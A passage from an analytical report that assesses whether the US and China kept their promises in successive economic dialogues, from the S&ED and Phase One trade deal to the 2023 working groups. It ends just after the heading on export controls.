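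The two governments later made a more conventional commitment to help the African Union set up the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, with American experts and a building that China would construct. The organisation opened officially in January 2017. The new Trump administration then pulled out over concerns about China's use of Africans' health data, according to Daniels, and China went ahead with the building. Those concerns may have been reasonable, but China did its part of this commitment and the United States did not. Critics who ask only whether Beijing keeps its word tend to overlook that possibility.

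### The investment treaty

The clearest failure was the bilateral investment treaty, under which each country would have guaranteed certain rights to the other's investors. American companies wanted it because China closed many industries to foreign owners or made them take a local partner. The two governments launched negotiations at the SED meeting of June 2008.

They then put the talks on hold while the United States rewrote its model treaty, the standard draft it negotiates from. The new model was not ready until 2012, so Washington was responsible for the first long delay.

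The S&ED of July 2013 seemed to produce a breakthrough. China agreed to negotiate a high-standard investment treaty that would treat American investors no worse than Chinese ones at every stage of an investment, including market entry. The only exceptions would be industries on a "negative list". Any industry not on the list would be open, including new ones, whereas a treaty that lists the open industries keeps a new one closed until it is added. This was a substantial concession for China, where officials were used to approving foreign investments case by case.

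But it shifted the dispute to what the lists would contain, since a government could accept the principle and then name so many industries that little changed. In July 2014 the two sides said they intended to settle the core issues and main articles by the end of that year, but they missed the date. They exchanged their first negative lists in June 2015, at the 19th session of the talks, seven years after the launch. At the S&ED later that month, both promised improved lists by early September.

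The two governments never concluded the treaty, and in 2017 the Trump administration replaced the S&ED with a new dialogue.

Almost every year from 2013, the S&ED announced some progress on the treaty, and several of the announcements were accurate. China accepted the negative list approach and submitted a list. But as with China's offers to join the WTO's procurement agreement, a government could keep every one of these promises without letting in a single foreign company, so scoring them one by one would overstate the progress. The annual meeting was good at getting negotiators to produce the next document, but it could not make either government accept the final terms. Nor could it deliver the two-thirds Senate vote that the United States needs to ratify a treaty.

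### The critics and the auditors' replies

Many critics thought the S&ED was not a real dialogue. They said Chinese officials arrived with fixed positions and had no authority to improvise, so nobody could settle anything at the meetings. The auditors largely accept this description of the ministers' meetings but say the useful exchanges took place elsewhere. Daniels gives the example of talks on increasing air traffic between the two countries. The Americans came with a theory of what was holding the Chinese back and learned that the Chinese saw quite different obstacles. She does not claim that this solved the problem.

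China had its own reasons for dissatisfaction. *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2017), a brief held by the National University of Singapore, describes a round, apparently that of 2010, at which China asked the United States to recognise it as a market economy and to relax controls on exports of technology with possible military uses. Market-economy status would have made it harder to impose high duties on Chinese goods in dumping cases. The two sides agreed on neither request, and Vice Premier Wang Qishan was left pressing for a timetable. Even so, the brief credits the meeting with putting relations back on track after a bad few months. Former officials similarly told the auditors that the S&ED was large enough to go ahead during a quarrel, which obliged both sides to meet and manage the dispute.

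The complaint about breadth is harder to answer, and the auditors offer little rebuttal. In almost every interview, they heard that some of the smaller dialogues under the S&ED were no longer useful and that officials needed a way to close them. One interviewee said that if the United States prioritises everything, it prioritises nothing. Jean-Marc Blanchard and Maya Horin, writing in a series listed on The Diplomat's *Strategic Security Dialogue* page, argued that the two countries should rethink the format before it lost all value. Daniels would keep the process but narrow it, and have officials publish statements of principle separately from new projects and signed agreements, so that readers know how much to expect of each.

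Some analysts also noticed that the annual lists repeated promises from earlier rounds or from the JCCT, often without reporting what had happened in between. Repetition can be legitimate, since a promise to keep reforming the currency may need restating for years, and Jasper points out that some commitments produced results only much later. But it can also lengthen an overall count, and make it look more favorable if the promises China repeated were the easy ones.

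A last group of critics objected to engagement itself, arguing that it made a rival stronger. Auditing whether promises were kept cannot settle that question, because if China's growing power is the danger, then cooperation that the auditors count as a benefit, such as advice on better regulation, is a harm.

### Whether China would have acted anyway

Jasper's general replies to the charge that China promised only what it already planned do not show that any particular promise changed what China did, but the charge can be tested on individual cases. Competition law is a good case because Jasper offers it as a success. In the S&ED, China promised to speed up its reform of monopolies, building on its 2008 anti-monopoly law. Jasper reports steady progress during the dialogue and a high point after it ended, when China created a regulator with much stronger enforcement powers.

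Judging by the timing, China would probably have done this anyway. The law was in force before the first S&ED round, so Beijing had already chosen its direction when it made the promise. The stronger regulator came after the last round, when relations were much worse and Beijing was unlikely to be trying to please Washington. China's leaders also had an obvious reason of their own to act, since a competition regulator gives the state more control over powerful companies in its home market. Some American influence is possible, because the earlier SED was already meeting when the law took effect and American officials may have improved the details by commenting on drafts, but the critics have the stronger case.

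The arrangement for avoiding satellite collisions is probably the S&ED's best-documented result. When the dialogue began, the Americans worried that a US and a Chinese satellite might collide and scatter debris across orbits that commercial satellites also use. Their only means of warning China was a fax number, and Daniels suggests that faxes to China often went unanswered. As officials got to know one another through the S&ED, they replaced the fax with a real-time email link. According to Yicai Global, the link connected the US Joint Space Operations Center with the Beijing Institute for Telecommunications and Tracking, and the two sides relied on fax before 2014.

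Both accounts come from the same audit, so they are not independent. But the change is specific, and China could not have made it alone, because a link needs both sides. The two governments might have set one up through another forum. This link continued after the dialogue ended, and in 2021, according to Yicai Global, the two sides were still routinely exchanging collision warnings.

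## The 2017 Comprehensive Dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to replace the S&ED at their first meeting, at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017. The new United States-China Comprehensive Dialogue was a cabinet-level framework that the two presidents would oversee. It split the S&ED's crowded agenda among four separately chaired dialogues on diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cyber security, and social and cultural issues.

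Xi proposed the four dialogues and Trump accepted them, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. The Americans contributed a plan to get results on trade within 100 days.

### Five meetings

All four dialogues met in 2017, but only the diplomatic and security dialogue seems to have met again.

| Date | Dialogue | US chairs | Chinese chairs | Result |
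|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2017 | Diplomatic and security | Rex Tillerson, James Mattis | Yang Jiechi | General statements on North Korea, maritime disputes and military contacts |
| 19 July 2017 | Economic | Steven Mnuchin, Wilbur Ross | Wang Yang | No joint statement |
| 28 September 2017 | Social and cultural | Rex Tillerson | Liu Yandong | Action plan on student exchanges and science |
| 4 October 2017 | Law enforcement and cyber security | Jeff Sessions, Elaine Duke | Guo Shengkun | Promises on deportation, drugs and cybercrime |
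| 9 November 2018 | Diplomatic and security | Mike Pompeo, James Mattis | Yang Jiechi, Wei Fenghe | No agreed measures |

Shortly before the first meeting, Trump tweeted that Xi's help with North Korea "has not worked out", as The Cipher Brief reported. The list of agreed points that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) published afterwards mostly restated existing positions, such as support for UN resolutions on North Korea. The only new task with a date was to identify gaps in African peacekeeping by the end of the year. *U.S., China Affirm North Korean Threat, Mattis Says* (Ferdinando, 2017) quotes Mattis calling the meeting a chance for "philosophical-level discussions", which is consistent with the list.

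The social and cultural meeting set a bigger target. China Daily (2017) reported that 100,000 Americans would get opportunities to study in China over four years. About 14,000 a year were going at the time, so meeting the target would have required nearly doubling that number. The pandemic closed China's borders before the four years were up. On China's new law on foreign non-governmental organisations, the two governments promised only another meeting, which they held on time in Beijing on 14 December, according to ChinaFile's *United States and China Hold Consultation about Foreign NGO Law* (2017).

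The law enforcement meeting produced a more specific commitment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), officials had three months to finalize a process for verifying the identities of people the United States had ordered to leave and issuing their travel documents within 30 days. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The two sides also reaffirmed the 2015 cyber agreement and hoped to measure their progress at another round in 2018.

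### The 100-day plan

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Initial Results of the 100-Day Action Plan* (2017), a joint text completed about a month after the summit, lists ten items. Six had a deadline of 16 July, the hundredth day, whereas few of the JCCT's commitments had any deadline. Ross, the commerce secretary, claimed that the plan did more than "the whole history of U.S.-China relations on trade". *The big China meeting with the 'un-Trumpian' ending* (Palmer, 2017) reports that his claim caused sniggering across Washington.

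China promised to admit American beef by 16 July and did so in late June, ending a ban of nearly 14 years. This is the framework's best-documented result. But the plan called for only "one more round of technical consultations", so negotiators had evidently almost finished. AmCham China, which represents American companies there, had been asking for an end to the ban since 2007. The summit probably did more to speed up China's decision than to change it.

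**Cooked poultry.** The United States was to publish a proposed rule by 16 July to allow imports of cooked chicken from China, and then begin the trade "as soon as possible". The US agriculture department published the proposal in June 2017 but did not issue the final rule until November 2019, two and a half years after the plan.

**Liquefied natural gas.** This item stated that the United States treated China no worse than other countries without an American free trade agreement, and that Chinese companies could negotiate contracts at any time. It did not open a market. Reuters reported, in an article Financial Tribune carried as *US-China Trade Talks Show No Concrete Progress*, that the negotiations had produced Chinese pledges to buy gas, but the plan contains none. A Chinese state company signed a long-term contract with Cheniere, an American exporter, in February 2018. That September,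 during the tariff dispute, China put a duty on American gas.

**Credit rating.** China was to let wholly foreign-owned firms provide credit ratings by 16 July. S&P was the first to win approval, in January 2019, 18 months after the deadline.

**Electronic payments.** By the same date, China was to let wholly American-owned card networks begin applying for licences, which "should lead to full and prompt market access". In June 2020, nearly three years later, American Express became the first American network to get a licence, through a joint venture with a Chinese company. The wording was part of the reason, since a government can let a company begin an application and then take years to decide it.

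One of the remaining items required a Chinese committee to assess eight American biotechnology products by the end of May. China had approved four by the July meeting, according to China Daily's *Positive Outcomes of the First China-U.S. Comprehensive Economic Dialogue* (2017).

A 100-day deadline works best for agreements that are nearly complete. It worked for beef, where little remained to negotiate, but it couldn't make a regulator license a foreign competitor to Chinese firms.

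### The economic meeting of July 2017

The two sides held more than 60 rounds of consultations before the economic dialogue met in Washington, according to China-US Focus' *China This Week* (2017). Ross scolded China over the trade imbalance in his opening remarks. A senior American official later listed the main US demands, according to Reuters' *Trade Talk Failure Casts Doubts on Trump's Ability to Resolve Issues* (2017). Washington wanted China to cut its excess steel capacity, car tariffs and subsidies for state-owned companies. It also wanted access to China's financial services market and an end to foreign ownership caps and rules that keep data inside China.

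The two sides agreed on almost none of this. They cancelled their news conferences and issued no joint statement. Ross and Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, published a five-paragraph statement, two paragraphs of which thanked the participants. The only new result they reported was that China "acknowledged our shared objective to reduce the trade deficit". According to the Chinese account, the dialogue had "achieved the expected objectives" and begun work on a one-year plan, which the American statement did not mention.

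The missing statement makes the gap between this meeting and its more successful predecessors look larger than it was. An industry official told Palmer that China had offered "crumbs" in other areas, which the Americans saw little advantage in announcing. At the S&ED, officials would probably have put such offers in a fact sheet. Bill Reinsch of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gave the administration some credit for not pretending.

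Observers at first blamed the failure on China's refusal to cut steel production. Paul Haenle, a former White House official for China, thought Beijing had expected "marginal progress on low hanging fruit" to satisfy Washington (Haenle, Jia and colleagues, 2017, *U.S. and Chinese Scholars Take on the U.S.-China Economic Dialogue*).

In August, *Donald Trump rejected China steel offer that his officials backed* (Sevastopulo, 2017) gave a different account. It reported that the week before the meeting, Beijing had offered to cut excess steel capacity by 150 million tonnes by 2022. Ross endorsed the offer, but Trump rejected it because he preferred tariffs. Ross tried again during the talks, and Trump refused again. A former official said Ross looked shocked when he went back to Wang Yang, the Chinese vice premier.

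This account relies on anonymous sources, though several people confirmed it and the White House declined to comment rather than deny it. The offer may also have been less generous than it sounded, because Beijing had already announced in 2016 that it would cut 100 to 150 million tonnes of steel capacity within five years. Still, the dialogue existed to bargain over offers like this, and its American chairs could not keep this one under negotiation.

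### Why the administration dropped the economic dialogue

At the end of November 2017, David Malpass, the Treasury under secretary for international affairs, said that the dialogue was "stalled" and that the administration had no plans to revive it, according to China-US Focus' *Trump puts talks to boost China economic ties on ice* (2017). The following February, Yang Jiechi told Chinese media that both countries had agreed to resume it as soon as possible. *US-China Cabinet-Level Talks in Limbo Amid Trade Dispute* (Ching, 2018) reports that the State Department's public statements did not mention this.

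On 18 March 2018 Malpass told a conference that he had "discontinued" the dialogue. Mohsin and McKee report in *U.S. official* that he said hours later he had misspoken, and that a Treasury spokesman insisted the dialogue had not ended. It never met again, but since the Treasury withdrew the only announcement of its end, it is best counted as lapsed rather than formally ended.

The American explanation was that Beijing was delaying reform, and that more talks of the same kind would only give it more time. Malpass said he saw no "path back toward a market orientation", according to AJOT, a transport trade journal. Timothy Adams, who had held Malpass's job under George W. Bush, described Washington's frustration after ten years of discussions. Dennis Wilder, another former Bush official, thought Trump wanted a more disruptive strategy than some of his cabinet did.

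The other explanation puts more of the blame on Washington. When Liu He, Xi's chief economic adviser, met Mnuchin in early 2018, he reportedly asked for one person to deal with and a list of specific demands. He also remarked that Bush had focused on monetary policy and Obama on investment. Claire Reade, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asked whether US officials had failed to sell a deal to their own president. Her colleague Scott Kennedy pointed out that the Treasury and Commerce Departments were short of political appointees and had about 90 days to prepare, whereas Obama's staff had worked on each meeting all year.

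The complaint about unclear demands is only partly convincing. The July list was long, and the Americans didn't say which items mattered most, but the Chinese can hardly have been in doubt about steel or ownership caps. The complaint about divided authority on the American side, a problem Paulson had once found in Chinese ministries, is much stronger. Ross led the trade talks but could not commit the president, and the White House advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro opposed a compromise with Beijing. By late August the most important trade work had passed to Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, whose office had no defined role in the dialogue.

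The American explanation has some support in the S&ED's record, since a decade of talks had not produced an investment treaty. But it does not explain why this meeting failed. The administration gave the new dialogue little chance. Trump turned down the largest known Chinese offer, and one meeting was hardly a fair test of whether Beijing would have delivered.

### The second security meeting

The diplomatic and security dialogue survived longer. Its second round took place in Washington on 9 November 2018, after a postponement. Eurasia Review's *US-China Defense Dialogue Dashes Hopes For Progress In South China Sea* attributes the delay to rising tensions between the two militaries. The United States had recently imposed sanctions on a department of China's armed forces, as The Diplomat's *The US and China Are Talking Again* (2018) notes, and US and Chinese warships had nearly collided in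 the South China Sea.

At the news conference, Yang told the Americans to stop sending ships there, and they refused, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top US officials reject Chinese demand to stop military moves*. The officials apparently agreed on no measures to make another near-collision less likely. Wei, the Chinese defence minister, still called the talks constructive. Meeting at all after such an incident may have had some value, though nobody can measure it.

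*Remarks by Secretary of State Michael R. Pompeo* (2018) described the round as preparation for the presidents' coming meeting at the G20 summit. No third round seems to have followed, and the Trump administration had abandoned the dialogue by 2019. The framework therefore lasted about 19 months, from April 2017 to November 2018, and lapsed without a formal end.

### A framework founded on two leaders

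At Mar-a-Lago the two presidents focused on getting to know each other. The framework moved quickly because they backed it. Officials agreed on ten trade items in about a month, and shipments of American beef to China began soon after.

It also tied the economic talks to whatever else the presidents wanted from each other. In April Trump said Chinese help with North Korea would earn Beijing better trade terms. By July he was frustrated with China over North Korea, and his administration was threatening sanctions on small Chinese banks. Mnuchin and Ross could do little about that dispute in a negotiation over car tariffs.

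Trump and Xi were on good terms when Malpass declared the economic dialogue stalled in November 2017, so a falling-out between them does not explain the framework's collapse. That month Trump visited Beijing, announced $250 billion in commercial deals and said he blamed earlier American presidents for the trade imbalance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2018). He could announce deals without any help from the dialogue.

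A dialogue that starts with a president's support can still last. The S&ED also began with an agreement between two presidents, but it inherited a working process from the SED and continued after Hu left office. Under Trump, the Treasury still had about half a dozen career staff assigned to the China dialogue, but in March 2018 Malpass would not say whether their office was open.

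## The Phase One trade agreement of 2020

After the talks of 2017 failed, the Trump administration turned to tariffs. Bown (2021) calculates in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement* that by January 2021 the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from 3 to 19 percent, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods from 8 to more than 20 percent. The Phase One agreement halted this escalation without reversing much of it. When it took effect on 14 February 2020, each government halved its latest round of tariffs and kept the rest. American tariffs still covered about two thirds of imports from China.

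The Phase One agreement tried to correct the main weaknesses of the earlier dialogues. It set purchase targets in dollars for specific years rather than making loosely worded promises, and it gave either government a way to punish a breach. It also scheduled at least 18 meetings a year, but it is unclear how many took place.

The agreement covered much less than the US had wanted. In 2018, after an investigation, the US government had accused China of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, stealing trade secrets and using state money to buy American firms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), some experts thought Chinese negotiators had pushed most industrial policy questions into later talks. No second phase followed.

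### Target and purchases

China promised to exceed its 2017 purchases from the United States by $76.7 billion in 2020 and by $123.3 billion in 2021, for the total of $200 billion that both governments advertised. The baseline was 2017 because the tariffs had reduced trade since then. The signed text, USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, divides the $200 billion into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

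Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, tracked the purchases every month. The table shows the first year's results for goods, in billions of dollars, based on American export statistics. In the last two columns, the amounts for the separate categories are approximate because they are calculated from Bown's percentages.

| Goods | Promised increase, 2020 | Promised increase, 2021 | Target for 2020 | Bought in 2020 |
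|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | 32.9 | 44.8 | 99 | 57 (57%) |
| Agricultural | 12.5 | 19.5 | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Energy | 18.5 | 33.9 | 26 | 10 (40%) |
| All goods | 63.9 | 98.2 | 159 | 94 (59%) |

Chinese import statistics give almost the same result, 58 percent of the target. Schonberg (2021) also arrived at 58 percent in *Reviewing China's Phase One Purchases in 2020*, written for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies.

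American goods exports to China grew by about a fifth in 2021, but the goods target grew by about as much. Fox Business' *China stiffed US on Trump Phase 1 trade agreement* reports Bown's final count, which includes services. China had agreed to buy $227.9 billion in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021, or $502.4 billion in all. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of that total.

That percentage makes the result look better than it was. Subtracting the promised increases leaves a 2017 baseline of $151.2 billion a year. If China had bought that much in both 2020 and 2021, its purchases would have totaled $302.4 billion, or 60 percent of its commitment. It actually bought almost $14 billion less, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised.

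Other official totals differ but support the same conclusion. In 2025 USTR put the commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which means China bought about 59 percent of what it had committed to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025) stated that China fell short by 60 percent on goods, but the 2026 edition corrects this to 60 percent fulfilled.

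The purchases were unusually easy to check because the two governments had agreed to judge them by official trade data. Trade Representative Lighthizer still disputed the results. When senators asked him about Bown's count in June 2020, he accused the Peterson Institute of having a "childish methodology". The following month the US Census Bureau began publishing its own monthly figures for the covered goods, which also showed China far behind. The governments kept their targets for individual products secret, however, so Bown had to estimate those.

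### Why China bought so much less

Officials in both governments have pointed to the pandemic to explain the shortfall in China's purchases. It did matter, especially for services such as business travel and tourism. China's economy grew by 2.3 percent in 2020, when forecasters had expected roughly 6 percent. But China imported more of the covered goods from the United States in 2020 than in 2019, while its imports of the same goods from other countries were flat. The pandemic also helped some American exporters, since China needed medical products.

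Aircraft account for more than a quarter of the goods shortfall in 2020. American aircraft sales to China fell from more than $18 billion in 2018 to $4.6 billion in 2020, less than a fifth of Bown's estimated target. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX from March 2019 to December 2020 after two crashes, and Boeing stopped producing it for several months. Boeing was not delivering the planes, so China could hardly import them. But the negotiators knew about the problem, because the MAX had already been grounded for ten months when the two governments signed the agreement.

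Energy accounts for roughly another quarter. It made up only 8 percent of the covered goods trade in 2017, or less than $8 billion, but China promised to add $18.5 billion to that in a single year. Bown cites a Bloomberg report that the American energy industry told the administration only after the signing that the United States lacked the capacity to meet the targets in the short run. Low oil prices then made the targets, which were set in dollars rather than barrels, even harder to meet.

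The tariffs also hurt American exports. China had put a 25 percent duty on American cars in 2018 while lowering its duty on cars from elsewhere. Tesla sped up construction of its Shanghai factory, and BMW moved production of some models from South Carolina to China. A purchase agreement could not easily bring those car exports back. China's finance ministry let companies apply for exemptions from its tariffs, which helped soybean sales but let Beijing decide who could import American goods cheaply, the kind of state control over trade that Washington had complained about for years.

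The targets were probably out of reach even without the pandemic. They required China to buy two thirds more of the covered goods in the first year than it had in 2017, and twice as much as in 2017 in the second. Bown called them "completely unrealistic" in an interview for Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*. Such high targets weaken the charge of bad faith, though Beijing did agree to them, and the Congressional Research Service lists China's efforts to diversify its sources of food and energy among the causes of the shortfall.

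The agreement does not fully explain why some products sold well. Chinese companies stockpiled American semiconductors because they feared new US export controls. China was already buying more American pork in 2019, after African swine fever had cut its pig herd by 40 percent. Its corn and wheat imports from every supplier rose sharply when it began to comply with a WTO ruling.

### China's account

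China's State Council Information Office (2025) presents the agreement as one episode in a conflict that Washington started. In its April 2025 white paper, the office accuses the United States of imposing tariffs on more than $500 billion of Chinese exports since 2018 and of trying to contain China. It says China was forced to respond with its own tariffs, and it cites the consultations that led to Phase One as evidence of China's commitment to dialogue.

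China can draw some further arguments from the text of the agreement. It was to buy the goods at market prices and on commercial considerations, and Washington had to help make them available. If an American action made the targets harder to meet, China could ask for consultations. Semiconductors were on the list of goods to buy, so US export controls on them could have been such an action, although the controls seem to have increased sales in 2020. Another clause required the two governments to consult if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event delayed compliance, but it did not cancel the obligation. China has a reasonable case for a delay in 2020, but a much weaker case that it met the purchase commitment.

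### Farming, finance, patents and technology

China complied better with the rules in the agreement's other chapters than with its purchase commitments, but Bown's count covers only the purchases. Most of the detailed assessments of the rules come from the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiated the agreement and had its own reasons to praise or criticise it.

**Agriculture.** The farm chapter covered non-tariff barriers such as inspections and approvals. Some commitments were very specific. In a side letter, China promised to add 23 American feed products to its import list within five working days of the agreement taking effect. AgNews 890, a farm news outlet, reports that in 2022 USTR considered China's implementation of the farm commitments "generally positive". But USTR found that China had not carried out important commitments on agricultural biotechnology, or the risk assessment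 it had promised for ractopamine, a drug that makes cattle and pigs grow faster. According to Mayer Brown's *USTR Releases Annual Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2022), USTR still called China "a difficult and unpredictable market" for American farmers.

**Financial services.** China agreed to relax some limits on foreign ownership and licensed a few American firms. It promised only to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, a commitment no firmer than the one in the 100-day plan. China still required foreign card companies to form joint ventures, as American Express had to do to get its licence in June 2020.

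The intellectual property chapter produced the agreement's best-documented result. China promised to make it easier for companies to sue over stolen trade secrets. If a company showed, for instance, that a competitor had access to its secret and was using materially the same information, the competitor would have to prove that it had not stolen the secret. China also agreed to stop requiring proof of actual losses before the police could open a criminal case, and to extend patents when its patent office caused unreasonable delays. The United States mostly affirmed that its own law already met these standards.

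Klein's *US says China has fallen short* reports that USTR acknowledged in 2021 that China had revised its patent, copyright and criminal laws and published several draft measures. USTR complained that these changes did not go far enough and needed effective enforcement, and a year later it was still waiting for China to finish some of the drafts. The agreement probably influenced the details of the reform, but it is less certain that the agreement caused it, because the text records Beijing's belief that stronger intellectual property protection would help build an innovative country.

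**Technology transfer.** China promised not to require or pressure foreign companies, formally or informally, to hand over technology. USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet* calls these commitments "novel" and "binding", but they are very hard to check. China had always denied forcing such transfers, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. An official can hint that a licence depends on sharing a design without publishing any rule, and a company that wants the licence has a reason not to report the hint.

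USTR's overall verdict on Phase One changed with the administration. In January 2021, under Trump, it called the agreement a success, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR: China's WTO compliance record 'remains poor'*. Under Biden, it credited China with carrying out some provisions but concluded that the agreement "did not meaningfully address the more fundamental concerns" about China's state-led economy. Bown agrees, finding no progress on subsidies. The Biden-era verdict fits the evidence better, because China changed a fair number of written rules but the agreement left its industrial policy largely alone.

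### The dispute procedure

The agreement's consultation offices were supposed to make all these promises enforceable. A complaint moves up through their three levels on the following timetable, which the governments can extend by agreement:

1. The complaining government sends a written appeal to the other side's office, which has 10 working days to assess it.
2. Officials from the two offices have 21 days from receipt of the appeal to settle it.
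3. If they fail, a deputy trade representative and a Chinese vice minister have until the 45th day.
4. The complaining government can then take the matter to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, who must meet within 30 days of its request.
5. If they fail too, the two sides discuss how to respond to the damage. Without an agreement, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or take another measure that it considers proportionate.

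Under the agreement's unusual enforcement rule, the accused government may not retaliate against or challenge the complaining government's measure if it thinks the measure was taken in good faith. If it sees bad faith, its only remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement, which takes 60 days. There is no outside judge, so the complaining government decides for itself whether the other broke a promise.

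Supporters could argue that the agreement's dispute procedure was faster than a WTO case and that its ban on retaliation would prevent another spiral of tariffs. But *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) questioned what the procedure added, because the Trump administration was already imposing tariffs whenever it disliked Chinese trade practices. The post also argued that, without an impartial ruling, China had little reason to react more calmly than before. *A New and Controversial Approach to Dispute Resolution* (Chow, 2021) objected more broadly that the procedure was part of an American effort to take over the WTO's role in settling disputes.

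There is no public sign that either government took an appeal through to retaliation. The procedure is confidential, so they may have settled or dropped complaints without outsiders knowing. Several things probably discouraged Washington from going further. The purchase targets applied to whole calendar years, so Washington could not prove a breach until the end of 2020, three weeks before Trump left office. The Biden administration then put the agreement under review. By the time the second year's figures came in, American officials admitted that they had little leverage to enforce the purchases, Fox Business reported. The United States already had tariffs on most Chinese imports, and if a new penalty had driven China out of the agreement, Washington would also have lost the commitments on patents and farm rules.

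### The investigation of 2025 and new purchase pledges

Trump ordered a review of China's compliance on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. On 24 October, USTR opened an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs and other penalties against unfair foreign trade practices. USTR's notice, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), called Phase One "a key success of President Trump's first term" but said China appeared to have broken its commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture, financial services and purchases. The notice gave figures only for purchases. USTR invited comments on the other commitments, including specific examples of breaches, and scheduled a hearing for 16 December.

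Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) notes that USTR's notice did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure. Section 301 was more convenient for Washington because, although USTR still had to request consultations with China, it could make the finding itself and choose from a wide range of penalties. The choice suggests that the agreement's procedure had little value even to the government that had promoted it.

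The following month the two countries extended a truce in their tariff dispute for a year, according to JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency. The Congressional Research Service's account of 21 May 2026 mentions no finding in the Phase One investigation. By then USTR had completed investigations of Chinese semiconductors and shipbuilding and found that it could penalize China's practices, but it had put off or suspended the penalties. It may be keeping the Phase One case in reserve too. Neither government appears to have withdrawn from the agreement, although its purchase targets ran out at the end of 2021. The text contained only a projection that purchases would keep growing from 2022 to 2025.

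Phase One shows why the baseline matters when judging the new pledges China made in late 2025 and 2026 to buy American farm goods. American soybean exports to China fell from $12 billion in 2017 to $3 billion in 2018, and by 2020 had only returned to their 2017 level. Measured from 2018, that would look like a large gain, but an increase that only restores trade lost in a tariff dispute should count as a recovery. Bown urged the two presidents in the week of their May 2026 summit to "establish something that is achievable", and he thought a Board of Trade could help ensure the promised transactions took place.

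## The economic, financial and commercial working groups of 2023 and what replaced them

By early 2023 American and Chinese economic officials had almost no regular meetings left. The cabinet-level dialogues had lapsed, and Phase One's purchase targets had expired. After meeting Xi in Bali in November 2022, President Biden told his departments to deepen their contacts with Beijing. The Commerce Department and the Treasury did so in August and September 2023, setting up a total of four channels with their Chinese counterparts.

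Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo agreed to two channels with China in Beijing on 28 August 2023. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce*, one was a working group on commercial issues, which would include company representatives, and the other was an exchange of information on how Washington enforces its export controls. The Treasury added an economic working group and a financial working group on 22 September. Both reported to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces Launch of Economic and Financial Working Groups* (2023).

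| Channel | US lead | Chinese lead | Rank | Known meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control enforcement exchange | Commerce Department | Ministry of Commerce | Assistant secretary | First meeting on 29 August 2023 |
| Commercial issues group | Commerce Department | Ministry of Commerce | Vice minister | April and September 2024 |
| Economic group | Treasury | Ministry of Finance | Vice minister | At least five, October 2023 to September 2024 |
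| Financial group | Treasury | People's Bank of China, the central bank | Vice minister | At least six by October 2024 |

The economic group began with a two-hour video call, according to the U.S. Treasury. The Treasury's *READOUT* (2024) of the fifth meeting shows that by September 2024 the group was meeting for two days in Beijing, and officials from other agencies were taking part. The groups were still a much smaller operation than the S&ED, with no large annual meeting and short public summaries instead of long lists of promises. That probably made the talks more useful to participants, who did not need something to announce each time, but it left outsiders with little to check.

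### Bank failures, overcapacity and company complaints

The best-documented result of the 2023 groups is an arrangement for financial emergencies. If a large bank operating in both countries failed, officials would have to decide quickly how to rescue it or wind it up, and a surprise decision in one country could spread the damage to the other. At a 2024 meeting of the financial group, the U.S. Treasury and the People's Bank of China exchanged letters on coordinating in such a crisis. They also exchanged contact lists and planned further technical exercises, according to the Treasury.

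As with the S&ED's satellite link, neither government could have set this up alone. But the evidence is the Treasury's own account, and there is no public sign that either side has used the lists in a crisis. Contact lists also go out of date. The group's American co-leader, Brent Neiman, was an assistant secretary, a post whose holder usually changes with the presidency.

The Treasury and the People's Bank also opened an exchange on money laundering. If it worked, it would lead to frozen accounts and prosecutions. But investigators keep much of the information behind such cases secret, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a tip from the other country made a difference.

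In the economic talks, American officials complained about industrial overcapacity, meaning that Chinese factories, often with state support, could make far more than customers in China would buy and sold the surplus cheaply abroad. China does not seem to have promised to cut production, and the talks did not settle the complaint. In November 2026 USTR (2026) ruled that the policies behind excess capacity in China and 13 other economies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce.

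The U.S. Commerce Department made a more specific request, to protect the confidential designs or formulas that companies may have to show officials when they apply for a Chinese licence. In August 2023, the department and China's commerce ministry agreed that experts would discuss how to do this. That November, they planned the discussions for January 2024, according to the department. American companies wanted a licensing process that protected their secrets, but a readout cannot show whether they got one.

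Raimondo also raised the cases of individual companies, including the chip makers Micron and Intel. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Micron's shares rose 3 percent that day, but that reflects only investors' hopes. Relief for a named company would be easy to verify, since the company could say whether it had got its licence or its customers back. More than two years later, The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced a new Chinese promise to end retaliation against American chip makers. Some of that retaliation may have been recent, but the 2023 talks had evidently not stopped the practice.

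### The dispute over export controls

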